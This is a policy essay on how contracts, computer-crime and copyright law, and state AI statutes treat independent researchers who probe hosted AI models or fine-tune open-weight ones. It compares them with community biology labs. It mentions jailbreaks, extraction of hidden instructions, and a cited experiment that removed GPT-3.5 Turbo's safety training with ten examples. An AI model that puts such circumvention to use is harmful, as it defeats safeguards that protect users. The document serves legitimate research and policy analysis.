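# How AI regulation should treat independent and amateur safety researchers: lessons from community biology labs

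## Unaffiliated AI researchers and community biology labs

Unaffiliated AI researchers study AI models without the backing of a developer, a university or a contracted evaluator (an outside body that a developer or government pays to test models). Some are professionals working in their own time, and others are amateurs who are unpaid or untrained. They look for dangerous behavior in commercial models, retrain models that companies release for download, and post their findings on blogs, on social media and in papers. Most of the rules they face come from companies and legislatures that had someone else in mind, usually a paying customer or a large AI company.

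Community biology labs are shared laboratories where members of the public run genetic experiments outside universities and companies. They appeared in the United States around 2010, and officials there soon had to decide how to treat capable people who answered to no institution. The same question now applies to unaffiliated AI researchers.

### Hosted models, open weights and fine-tuning

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. An outsider's options for using a model depend mostly on who holds its weights. A hosted model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it through an account, either on a chat page or through an API, which lets their own software send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights,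 run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access. At one intermediate level, customers can retrain a hosted model through the API without holding a copy of it.

A company that hosts its model can read the prompts, filter the answers, close an account and repair a fault for every user at once. If it releases the weights, it can do none of this to the copies people download. Code and model sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it, and no one can make them install a fix.

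Hosted models also come with a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the usage policy from the terms of service. The usage policy lists what people may and may not do with the model, and it generally forbids prompts that draw out a range of undesirable answers, including many that no law prohibits. The terms of service are the legal rules of the account. Breaking the usage policy breaks the terms, and the company can then close the account or go to court. This is a problem for anyone who tests safety, because they have to ask a model forbidden questions to find out whether it will answer them.

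Asking such questions is the main part of probing, which means testing a model through its inputs and outputs to find harmful or unintended behavior. Red teaming is probing in which the tester acts as an attacker. The term comes from military exercises, and in computer security it used to imply that the target had authorized the attack. AI researchers use it more loosely. Longpre and colleagues, for example, apply it to outsiders who test released systems with or without the company's explicit consent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

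Probing a language model takes little equipment and no programming, since the tester works in ordinary language. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were probing models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Eight had doctorates, two had stopped at high school, one had dropped out of community college and one listed their education as "self-taught". Their job titles included research scientist, penetration tester (someone who attacks computer systems with the owner's permission), artist, game designer and "inventory at a weed farm". Most did it out of curiosity and for fun, and partly out of worry about the harm the models might do. The interviewers started with the most visible people in the online forums and asked each one for further names, so quieter probers, and any with bad intentions, were unlikely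 to be included. Several interviewees worked at Microsoft, Google or a university, so the study is better evidence about probing in general than about unaffiliated researchers. It does show that, at the start, people with very different amounts of schooling were doing the same thing, and that model developers were reading the results.

The other main activity is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change its behavior, at a small fraction of the original cost. A leading model costs its developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but a hobbyist can fine-tune a small open-weight model on a home graphics card or a machine rented by the hour. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning can undo that training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised the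 safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own API, with as few as ten adversarial examples and for less than $0.20. That model is long out of date, but the experiment shows the difficulty with this kind of research. Someone who wants to learn why safety training fails has to make it fail, and then has a model without safeguards on their disk.

Longpre and colleagues describe the choice between hosted and open-weight models as a trade-off. Researchers would rather test the hosted systems that millions of people rely on, but rigorous work often requires a view of the model's internal calculations, a version from before safety training, and a model that doesn't change from week to week. Companies rarely give outsiders any of these for hosted models. Researchers who download an open-weight model can inspect its internal calculations and keep it unchanged, and they can sometimes get the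 version from before safety training too.

Many people alter models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Models from unaffiliated users accounted for 38.7% of downloads, more than those from any single country's organizations. Among models created in the last year of the period, the share was 33.8%. The count excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software fetches many of those without anyone using them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees through 1.86 million models on the site by linking each fine-tuned model to its parent. Some lineages span many generations.

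Very little of this appears to be safety research. Much of the adaptation that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found consists of compressing models to run on cheaper machines or adjusting image generators to an artistic style. Fewer than half of the models on the site had reached 200 downloads. These figures matter because a rule about who may fine-tune a model would apply to everyone doing this work, including a small number of safety researchers who are not labelled as such.

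### Community labs and their members

The idea of a popular movement of amateur biotechnologists emerged around 2000, after scientists finished a working draft of the human genome. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) describes an early landmark five years later, when the researcher Rob Carlson wrote in *Wired* about building a laboratory in his garage with equipment bought online. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell then started DIYbio.org, a message board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that announced evenings in local bars where small groups did simple experiments such as extracting DNA from strawberries. Both founders had jobs connected to the science, Bobe with the Harvard geneticist George Church and Cowell with iGEM, an annual international genetic engineering competition that began at MIT and screens its teams' projects for safety.

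The 2008 recession helped the movement grow. It left skilled graduates without work, and shrinking biotechnology companies sold their used equipment on eBay at prices hobbyists could afford. Within about two years, people who had been experimenting in kitchens and garages were pooling their money to rent commercial space. The first community lab, Genspace, opened in Brooklyn, and BioCurious followed in Silicon Valley. These labs rely on members' dues, donations, paid classes and volunteers. By late 2013, there were at least 14 in Europe and North America.

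Most of the work in community biology labs is modest. Grushkin and colleagues ran the first survey of DIY biology (biological experimentation outside universities and companies, in community labs or at home) in early 2013 and got 359 replies. In the previous two years, 45% of respondents had added a gene to bacteria, and only 13% had synthesized one. Nearly all kept to biosafety level 1, the lowest containment level, which is for organisms not known to cause disease in healthy adults. Twelve people out of 210 had worked at level 2, mostly with human cell lines. Only 8% worked exclusively at home, which matters for oversight because people in a shared room can see what the others are doing.

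That survey predates cheap gene editing. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes kits that cost about $200 and use CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at a chosen point. Its examples of CRISPR projects include glowing beer and a dog breeder's attempt to correct a mutation that gives Dalmatians bladder stones. The Open Insulin Project, which began in a community lab in Oakland in 2015, aims to make insulin for $7 a vial.

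The best data on the members come from a newer survey, which the sociologist Anna Verena Eireiner ran from March to November 2021 and reported in *Extra-institutional science* (2025). Of the 152 people who gave usable answers, 92% had at least some college education, and 76% held a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. More than half had worked in academia, including 21% who had a job there at the time and another 35% who had had one before.

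The respondents answered a notice on Twitter, Facebook, Slack or a mailing list, and the movement's main online group had over 5,100 members. Eireiner's record of the data, *DIY Biology* (2025), explicitly warns that the sample does not represent the whole movement. Well-connected members with professional habits were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of graduates may be lower. But the 2013 survey found similar levels of education, with 19% of respondents holding a doctorate-level degree and 27% a master's. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* adds that the members who do the more sophisticated experiments tend to be the trained ones.

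The word "amateur" is misleading if it suggests someone who does not know the subject. *Mapping do-it-yourself science* quotes a definition of amateur biologists as people who experiment "as an avocation rather than a vocation", which describes their pay and purpose, not their skill. Eireiner prefers the term "extra-institutional science" because what these people share is working outside an institution. The term fits AI at least as well, since a machine-learning engineer who tests a rival company's model on a Sunday has a professional's skill but lacks professional standing.

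### Why compare them

Oversight of research usually works through organizations. A university biologist who wants to alter a microbe has to satisfy a safety committee, backed by a funder who can withdraw the grant and an employer who can dismiss the biologist. If something goes wrong, an organization with money and insurance can be held responsible. Most of these safeguards are missing when someone does the same experiment outside an organization. In the United States, as Mehlman and colleagues explain, National Institutes of Health oversight covers only research that has federal funding or takes place at academic institutions that receive it. It therefore doesn't cover a community lab funded by dues and evening classes. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, from August 2026, still lists DIY biology communities among the weakly governed places where research happens.

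AI research has a similar arrangement, with companies in the place of funders. Some developers run programs that give selected researchers permission to test their models. Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute for independent access, and report a strong impression among researchers that it helps to know someone at the company. Their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and dates from 2024. Still, programs that select by reputation or affiliation will tend to miss researchers who have neither.

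Community labs have also partly built the missing institution for themselves. At BioCurious, every member who works at the bench must take a safety orientation, whatever their degrees, and a committee reviews requests to use organisms not on an approved list. Eireiner suggests that such labs may in time become a fourth home for science, alongside academia, industry and government. Biology's more than a decade of experience with community labs can help show whether volunteers who study AI could build similar institutions.

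Differences between the two fields limit the comparison. Biology experiments require DNA and reagents, which suppliers can refuse to sell, and practical skill that written instructions do not easily replace. A person with an open-weight model needs only computing time, and can copy a result perfectly and send it anywhere. Developers of hosted models, however, have more control over their users than any supplier of laboratory equipment has ever had over its customers, because they can watch every experiment as it happens and stop it.

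### Three researchers and four positions

General talk about "independent researchers" hides how different their situations are. Three invented cases cover most of the range.

Marta is a hospital pharmacist with a $20-a-month account on a hosted model. In the evenings she tests whether it will give dangerous drug advice to a user who seems distressed, and whether it will do so when she splits her questions into small, harmless-looking parts. The usage policy forbids many of her prompts. She wants to send the developer a flaw report, a notice that the model behaves in a harmful or unintended way, and later write about the flaw publicly. She knows a great deal about drugs but nothing about machine learning. The company cannot distinguish her from a customer who intends to use the answers.

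Owen is a programmer between jobs. He has downloaded an open-weight model to a computer in his spare room and fine-tunes it on a series of small datasets, measuring after each one how many harmful requests it still refuses. He hopes to explain why safety training fails under fine-tuning. No company can see his work or shut it off. He ends up with a dozen altered models, a few of which refuse nothing, and has to decide whether to publish only the paper or also the data and weights.

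The Saturday group has ten volunteers who met online and share a server. They probe hosted models and fine-tune open ones. Under their own rules, two other members must approve an experiment before it runs, the server keeps a log, and altered weights stay on the server. The group resembles a community lab more closely than Marta or Owen does, but it isn't legally registered, it has no insurance, and no outsider checks that members follow the rules.

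There are four main positions on cases like these. Supporters of self-governance would leave the rules to the researchers' own communities, with codes of conduct and volunteer review boards, much as Mehlman and colleagues recommend for genetic experimenters. Supporters of a safe harbor, including Longpre and colleagues, ask developers to promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and under stated conditions, or close their accounts. Advocates of screening want researchers' identities and plans checked before they get the riskier kinds of access, as iGEM does with its teams' projects. Advocates of restriction would limit which models the public can download or who may fine-tune them, because nobody can recall a released model or guarantee its safeguards. *Beyond the binary*, a proposal from the think tank CFG, takes a milder view and would release models in tiers according to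 demonstrated safety.

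## What current law can do to a researcher who probes a model

So far, the penalty researchers have faced for probing hosted models is losing their accounts. They could also be sued or prosecuted, mostly under laws written long before chatbots existed, and courts have not settled how far those laws reach.

A researcher's legal exposure depends a good deal on whose computer runs the model. Marta, the pharmacist, sends her prompts to a company's machines under a contract, so contract law, computer-crime law and part of copyright law can all apply. Owen fine-tunes a downloaded model on his own computer. Computer-crime laws punish people for accessing computers without permission, so his main legal obligation is to follow the license that came with the weights. The Saturday group does both kinds of work. Because it isn't a registered organization, a company with a complaint would pursue its members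 personally.

### Terms of service and closed accounts

OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 barred customers from bypassing its safety measures or its rate limits, which cap how often a user may send requests. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 barred attempts to bypass its models' guardrails, such as by jailbreaking, without the company's prior permission. Neither rule made an exception for people with good motives.

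The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator would produce close copies of copyrighted images. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned him after he first reported his results and added a warning to its terms that users who try to infringe intellectual property may face "legal action or a permanent ban from the Service". Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, but the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

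Other researchers have changed their experiments to avoid a ban. A team testing jailbreak prompts on several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of its main study, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. The team reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Enforcement seems to vary a lot between companies, and researchers can't reliably tell in advance how strict a company will be.

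A developer could also sue for breach of contract, but contract damages compensate for a loss, and a few hundred prompts on a paid account cost the company very little. Closing the account is faster and requires neither a judge nor proof of harm. Longpre and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on safe harbors, put the cost of repeated suspensions at hundreds of dollars and noted that companies also block the credit cards and email addresses of people they ban. The Copyright Office objected that they cited no source for the dollar figure and did not compare it with a typical research budget. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the expense would be a greater burden for Marta than for a university laboratory, since she has no research budget.

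### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a federal crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. The computer's owner can also sue, but usually must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. For decades lawyers argued about whether breaking a website's terms of service makes a visit unauthorized. If it does, Marta's forbidden prompts could be crimes.

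The Supreme Court answered part of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for his job. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to see that information and his corrupt purpose did not turn the search into computer fraud. The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down for a given person and a given part of a computer.

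On that reasoning Marta has a good defense, because her subscription opens the gate to the model and asking a forbidden question doesn't close it. But in a footnote the justices left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract can be one too. A federal trial court in Washington had already held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers would not violate the CFAA by breaking job websites' terms to open fictitious accounts and test for discrimination, though other courts are free to disagree.

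A ban weakens the researcher's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Power Ventures acted without authorization when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a personal ban, as Southen did, looks more like Power Ventures than like Sergeant Van Buren.

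Under a policy the Justice Department adopted in May 2022, federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" where the conduct was good-faith security research. But Disclose.io, a project that urges organizations to publish rules for receiving reports of security flaws, points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that the policy creates no right a defendant can enforce in court. The Department can also change the policy at any time, and the policy does not stop a company from suing.

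It is also unclear how much AI research counts as security research. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warn that existing protections may not cover people who test models for problems such as discrimination, inaccuracy and sexual images of real people, because these aren't clearly matters of security. The same doubt applies to Marta's work, since a chatbot that gives a distressed person dangerous drug advice is unsafe in the ordinary sense, but nobody has broken into anything. After the 2024 copyright decision, Geiger and Chopra reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws.

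### Section 1201 and the exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had pirated films and music in mind, but software is also copyrighted, so the ban extends to the locks on phones, tractors and medical scanners. A copyright owner who wins a case can collect between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. A researcher who sends thousands of automated prompts could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars or more if each prompt counted as an act.

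Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for another that would let researchers study bias in generative AI models. Academics, including Longpre, and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers, asked the Register to widen the proposed exemption to all research on whether AI is trustworthy. Trade groups for the entertainment and software industries opposed the request.

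The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. She agreed that the research was valuable and probably infringed no copyright. But she objected that the obstacle was the companies' control over their systems, not section 1201, because they could still close researchers' accounts even with an exemption. She also went through the researchers' methods one by one and doubted that they were circumvention.

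She began with accounts. A password check is a textbook example of an access control, so someone who hacked a login system could well violate section 1201. But the researchers had described opening new accounts with valid details after a ban. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question hold that using a valid login is not circumvention, even when the user has no right to use it.

Researchers told the Register that they dealt with rate limits by having their software wait longer after each error message, or by switching between internet addresses. Waiting is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it, and OpenAI's instructions explained how to program the delay. The Register had little evidence about switching addresses, but thought the law probably didn't cover that either.

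The largest part of the Register's analysis concerned safeguards, meaning the filters, hidden instructions and safety training that make a model refuse harmful requests. To count under section 1201, a measure must normally require some information or process from the user before it grants access, as a lock requires a key. A model's safeguards have no such requirement, because an almost endless variety of prompts will get through them. The system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other. The prompt defeats the safeguard's purpose, but the Register saw no sign that it disables or bypasses the technology itself.

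She applied similar reasoning to fine-tuning. Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control, in part because researchers have shown that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. This is reassuring for Owen, but the discussion was short and her analysis as a whole concerned hosted systems. She left open-weight models aside because the petitioners gave no example of section 1201 hindering research on them.

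The petitioners also argued that fear of section 1201 deterred people from doing the research. The Register accepted that this could happen even without a lawsuit or a threatening letter. But the petitioners cited no project that had been abandoned because of this law, and she considered that important because she thought a claim against the researchers would be weak anyway. She also worried that an exemption could backfire, because readers might infer that any testing outside its terms was illegal.

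The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the Register, partly disagreed with her. It supported an exemption and believed that some researchers feared section 1201 itself, not just losing their accounts. It agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits, but not about jailbreaks. In its view, a prompt that extracts a model's hidden instructions circumvents an access control if the developer has trained the model not to reveal them. This disagreement matters in practice because people who probe models commonly try to extract hidden instructions.

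The Librarian followed the Register's advice in the final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Geiger and Chopra still treated the result as good news. A researcher threatened under section 1201 for jailbreaking a chatbot can now respond by quoting the government's copyright experts. Geiger had argued for the exemption at the hearings, so he had some reason to present a defeat favorably, but his reading matches the text. The protection is weaker than an exemption would have been. Courts may consider the Register's views but don't have to follow them, and she stressed that she was not approving of the conduct. Geiger and Chopra also note that breaking encryption to study something other than security probably remains illegal.

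The Register also warned anyone who seeks an exemption again that she would have "significant reservations" about covering tests on other people's servers, where the company pays for the computing and might respond by offering less free or cheap service. The existing exemption for security research avoids that problem by requiring a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, so it is of little use to someone who tests a hosted model against the company's wishes.

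The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the timetable for the round now under way, whose exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On October 28, 2026, the Office issued a notice that sorts requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The Register intends to recommend renewing all existing exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices, which has to go through the full process again.

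The security research exemption is therefore likely to continue. In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, a newsletter for investors, Gayed (2026) describes classes for captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of the classes he describes concerns AI research, but he doesn't name all ten. He also cites a remark in the notice that an exemption for data mining lets academic researchers break digital locks to compile training data. Only researchers at nonprofit institutions qualify for that exemption, so Marta, Owen and the Saturday group can't use it. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, people who probe models will have to rely on the Register's 2024 reasoning until at least 2030.

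### Lawsuits so far

The Copyright Office's 2024 record contains no case of a developer suing, or threatening to sue, a good-faith researcher under section 1201. The closest example is a February 2024 court filing in which OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, accused the newspaper of hacking its products. The *Times* had used prompts to get the model to reproduce its articles. The Register of Copyrights found the accusation vague and not clearly connected to section 1201.

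In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its hosted image generator, defeated the filters and sold the access to others. The complaint relied on both the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Marta's work is very different from stealing credentials and selling access, and the case is no evidence that Microsoft would sue a researcher. But it shows that a developer's lawyers are willing to use these laws when someone gets past a filter.

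The best example of a suit against actual researchers comes from social media. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts to measure hate speech on the platform. X claimed breach of contract and a violation of the CFAA. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published. The group won at that stage, but it had lawyers and donors. An unaffiliated researcher who received the same complaint might well take the work down and apologize, even if the claims were weak.

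### State laws on frontier AI

American states have begun to pass laws aimed at advanced AI. These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, and usually define those models by the computing power used to train them. The most common duties are to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Disclose.io examined ten such measures in seven states in August 2026. Four were already law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York.

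None of the ten creates an offense for researchers, makes them liable for anything, or gives them a safe harbor. The legislators were thinking about very large companies and very large disasters. Connecticut, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve either expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model that carries out a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight.

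Disclose.io argues that these laws can still affect researchers indirectly. A developer with a documented duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to find weaknesses in its network, and the tester asks a hosted model to help interpret a scan. The request may look the same as one from a criminal, and the model has no access to the signed contract. Most of the measures give the developer no reason to ask whether the hospital agreed. The damage thresholds don't remove the problem, because a developer has to base its filters on what a model could help someone do, before anyone has done it.

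The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and Disclose.io itself calls it an inference. Developers were already refusing requests for help with hacking before any of these bills existed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice. If so, the laws may have changed developers' paperwork more than their filters. It is also early to look for an effect, since California's law has applied only since January 2026 and Connecticut's since October, and those in New York and Illinois start on January 1, 2027.

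Someone could test the claim by sending the same legitimate security requests to hosted models before and after each law takes effect. The result would still be hard to interpret, because models are also getting better at hacking, which would lead a careful developer to tighten its filters with or without a law. Government pressure can also favor researchers. Draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, recommends that developers offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith, and help those they have vetted. On present evidence, the laws probably add a little to the filtering that companies would have done anyway. Any such effect would fall mainly on people who study hacking and weapons. These statutes give a company no reason to stop Marta from asking about drug doses.

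The strength of the pressure depends on each law's wording. A bill in Michigan would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). The phrase covers any amount of help from the model and doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tester with a contract. California, Illinois and New York use narrower wording that requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. This excludes cases where a person directs each step, but it could still include an automated scanner that an authorized tester leaves running overnight.

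Connecticut adopted the narrower formula and also defined "cyberattack" as access to a computer, system or network, without authorization or beyond the authorization granted, that impairs the integrity or availability of data or of a system. Because the definition covers only unauthorized access, a test that the hospital has agreed to isn't a cyberattack, however automated it is. Disclose.io recommends that other states copy this and add a sentence to each bill saying that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. The sentence wouldn't oblige developers to allow anything, but their lawyers could cite it if an auditor asked why a model answers questions about hacking.

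Connecticut's definition helps people who use a model to test something else more than it helps people who test the model itself. The hospital's tester has permission from the network's owner, but Marta would need permission from the developer, and her whole difficulty is that she doesn't have it. She is probably outside the definition anyway, because a jailbreak leaves the developer's data and systems working as they did before. But the definition only determines which risks the developer must plan for, so the developer can still close her account, in Connecticut as anywhere else.

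California does require its emergency services office to run a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. The term covers only very serious events, so a finding like Marta's would probably not qualify.

Congress could overturn much of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. It too lacks any provision for security research, and as of late August it had no hearing date.

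### Britain and Portugal

British law is harsher as written. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the Act has no defense for research or for acting in the public interest. Authorization depends on whether the person in control of the computer consented to access "of the kind in question". A prosecutor could argue that a developer consents to ordinary chats but not to jailbreaks, an argument that *Van Buren* makes harder in the United States. Prosecuting on that basis would be an aggressive use of the Act, since someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is using a program that the company already lets them use.

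Security professionals in Britain have campaigned for years to change the law. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they keep to certain safeguards. Such a defense would be stronger than the American prosecution policy, because a defendant could rely on it in court.

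In December 2025, a decree in Portugal added an article to the country's cybercrime law that exempts people from punishment for unauthorized access if they were looking for vulnerabilities in the public interest. The researcher must not have created the flaw and may not seek any profit beyond ordinary professional pay. The researcher may do only what is needed to find the flaw, and may not use methods such as phishing, malware or overloading a service. The researcher must also report the flaw promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center and, within ten days after the owner fixes it, delete any data obtained.

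These conditions concern what a researcher does, so an amateur can meet them as well as a professor can. The Saturday group could adopt most of them as house rules now. But the Portuguese exemption covers vulnerabilities in computer systems, and it is doubtful whether bad drug advice from a working chatbot is one. The exemption also removes only criminal liability, so a developer could still ban a Portuguese researcher who met every condition.

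## The case for self-governance: codes of conduct and review boards

Supporters of self-governance would rely mostly on rules that amateurs write and enforce themselves, partly because they think amateurs know enough to write good ones. Todd Kuiken, who studied DIY biology at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, helped organize the workshops that produced the movement's first codes. In 2016, he argued in Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* that such rules work only if the people they apply to have developed and agreed on them together. He also thought DIY biologists had been quicker than professionals to consider safety. They wrote their codes when they had hardly any laboratories, whereas much of the debate over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in ferrets took place when the work was already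 under review for publication.

Mehlman and colleagues think the most important benefit of self-governance is that it makes experimenters less likely to go underground, where fewer people would be watching their risky work. The Conversation also published a warning that heavy use of the law could drive experimenters underground. Mehlman and colleagues give no example of a community that did this after a crackdown, but they describe a smaller evasion. Some DNA and reagent suppliers agreed to ship only to business addresses, and experimenters reported that they could get around this by inventing a company name, so the suppliers still made the sale but had less accurate information about the buyer.

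In *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), Lalitha Sundaram argues that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how much the labs already regulate themselves. She asks whether an unregulated activity has to be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer. According to Erikainen's *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (2022), one reason she gives for doubt is that many members are also professional scientists and bring their employers' safety habits with them.

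None of these writers thinks self-governance will always be enough. Mehlman and colleagues call the present arrangement adequate "at this time" because they know of no dangerous lapses in community labs, but they accept that serious lapses might justify outside regulation. They openly recommend stronger self-governance as a way to avoid it. The Wilson Center's *Community Ethics for DIYBio's Survival* describes a similar motive among DIY biologists, who felt they had to prove their ethics to a nervous public. The threat of regulation may therefore be part of why self-governance works.

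### The codes of 2011 and the ethics document of 2019

DIYbio.org held two congresses in 2011, in London in May and in San Francisco in July, and the delegates to each drafted a code. Both are on its *Code of Ethics* page. The North American code has seven principles and the European code has ten, each a sentence or less. The entire safety principle in both is "Adopt safe practices." The European code omits the North American principle in praise of tinkering and adds modesty ("Know you don't know everything") and accountability for one's actions. Neither code has a complaints procedure or penalties, and nobody has formally revised either one since.

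Kuiken recalled in 2020 slides for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that only a handful of labs existed when the delegates met. The delegates therefore had few established practices to write down, which helps explain the vagueness.

Even a vague rule gave people a standard to cite when they objected to someone's conduct. In 2015 Josiah Zayner, who sells gene-editing kits to the public, ran a crowdfunding campaign with a video that showed petri dishes stored next to food in a refrigerator. Kuiken objected that this did not seem to comply with the code. But there was no one to hear a complaint, and by the time Kuiken's essay appeared, Zayner had raised more than $62,000, six times his original goal.

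The movement's second attempt was the Global Community Bio Summit's *Community Ethics* (2019), which participants at an annual meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, agreed on by consensus. It has 12 principles, each with questions for local groups to discuss. Under safety, for example, groups are to ask how they can "protect each other and create resources for communities to experiment safely". Questions suit a movement whose labs work under different national laws, but they give a lab no rule under which to discipline a member. The participants called it a living document and numbered it version 1.0, which was still the version on the summit's website in December 2025.

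According to the Progress Educational Trust, the bioethicist Alex Pearlman led the workshop on these guidelines. She also co-wrote Mehlman's paper and the main study of a community biosafety board, so someone who helped build self-governance also produced some of the best evidence on it.

### The handbook and the rules of a lab

The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, a shared online document of about 260 pages, gave labs practical instructions in 2020. It recommends that each lab appoint at least one person to screen projects for safety, with a committee to help, and recruit outside advisers for questions beyond the committee's knowledge. It also advises labs to write a procedure for removing members into their membership agreements and to record each case from several points of view. Penalties can range from a cooling-off period to a permanent ban. When seriously ill people write in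 hoping for a cheap treatment, the handbook advises labs to ignore the request, decline it with compassion or refer the person to professionals.

Mehlman and colleagues note that the handbook contains no specific safety advice on CRISPR, because its writers could find no official guidelines to draw on. It also gives no guidance on whether someone who learns of a dangerous experiment should report it. Genspace's *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook Portal* page labels the text a beta draft and invites comments.

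Individual labs set the rules that have real force. At BioCurious, members must submit every project and protocol to a safety committee and tell the lab about every reagent before bringing it in. Work stays at biosafety level 1 unless the lab notes otherwise. Members may not take samples from people or inject anyone, and genetically modified material may not leave the lab that made it. The committee can approve or reject an experiment and, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, can also change its design.

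Community labs copy safety rules from each other. In 2012, the Baltimore Under Ground Science Space (BUGSS) adapted its first safety manual from BioCurious's. The lab revised it in 2019 to allow some animal work and completely rewrote it in 2025 to match what members actually do (Burkett and Wonilowicz, *BUGSS Safety Manual*, 2025). The manual has therefore kept up with practice much better than the codes written for the whole movement.

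Labs also differ in what they try to control. Counterculture Labs in California allows some work at biosafety level 2, which covers moderate hazards. According to Wellcome Collection, every project at Biomakespace in Britain needs the same risk assessment as it would in a mainstream laboratory. MakeHaven, a shared workshop with a biology lab, requires all work to be legal and gives the door code only to people who have completed safety training. It explicitly declines to judge whether an experiment is ethical or good science. A researcher with a safe but objectionable project could probably find a lab that would allow it.

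All these rules depend on the lab having something the member wants. A member who ignores the safety committee loses access to the lab's bench and freezer, which would be expensive to replace.

### The advice service that closed

A person experimenting at home has no safety committee. In January 2013 DIYbio.org started Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service for such people, with money from the Wilson Center and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Anyone could send in a question, and a panel of volunteers, mostly university biosafety officers, met to discuss it and published an answer. DIYbio.org's history of the service, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, lists 14 contributors, several of whom also helped run their universities' programs for handling the most dangerous pathogens.

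In the service's closure notice, also titled *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, the organizers admitted that they often knew little about the questioner's workspace, although "context matters a lot". A separate *disclaimer* warned that answers were for educational purposes only and came without any guarantee.

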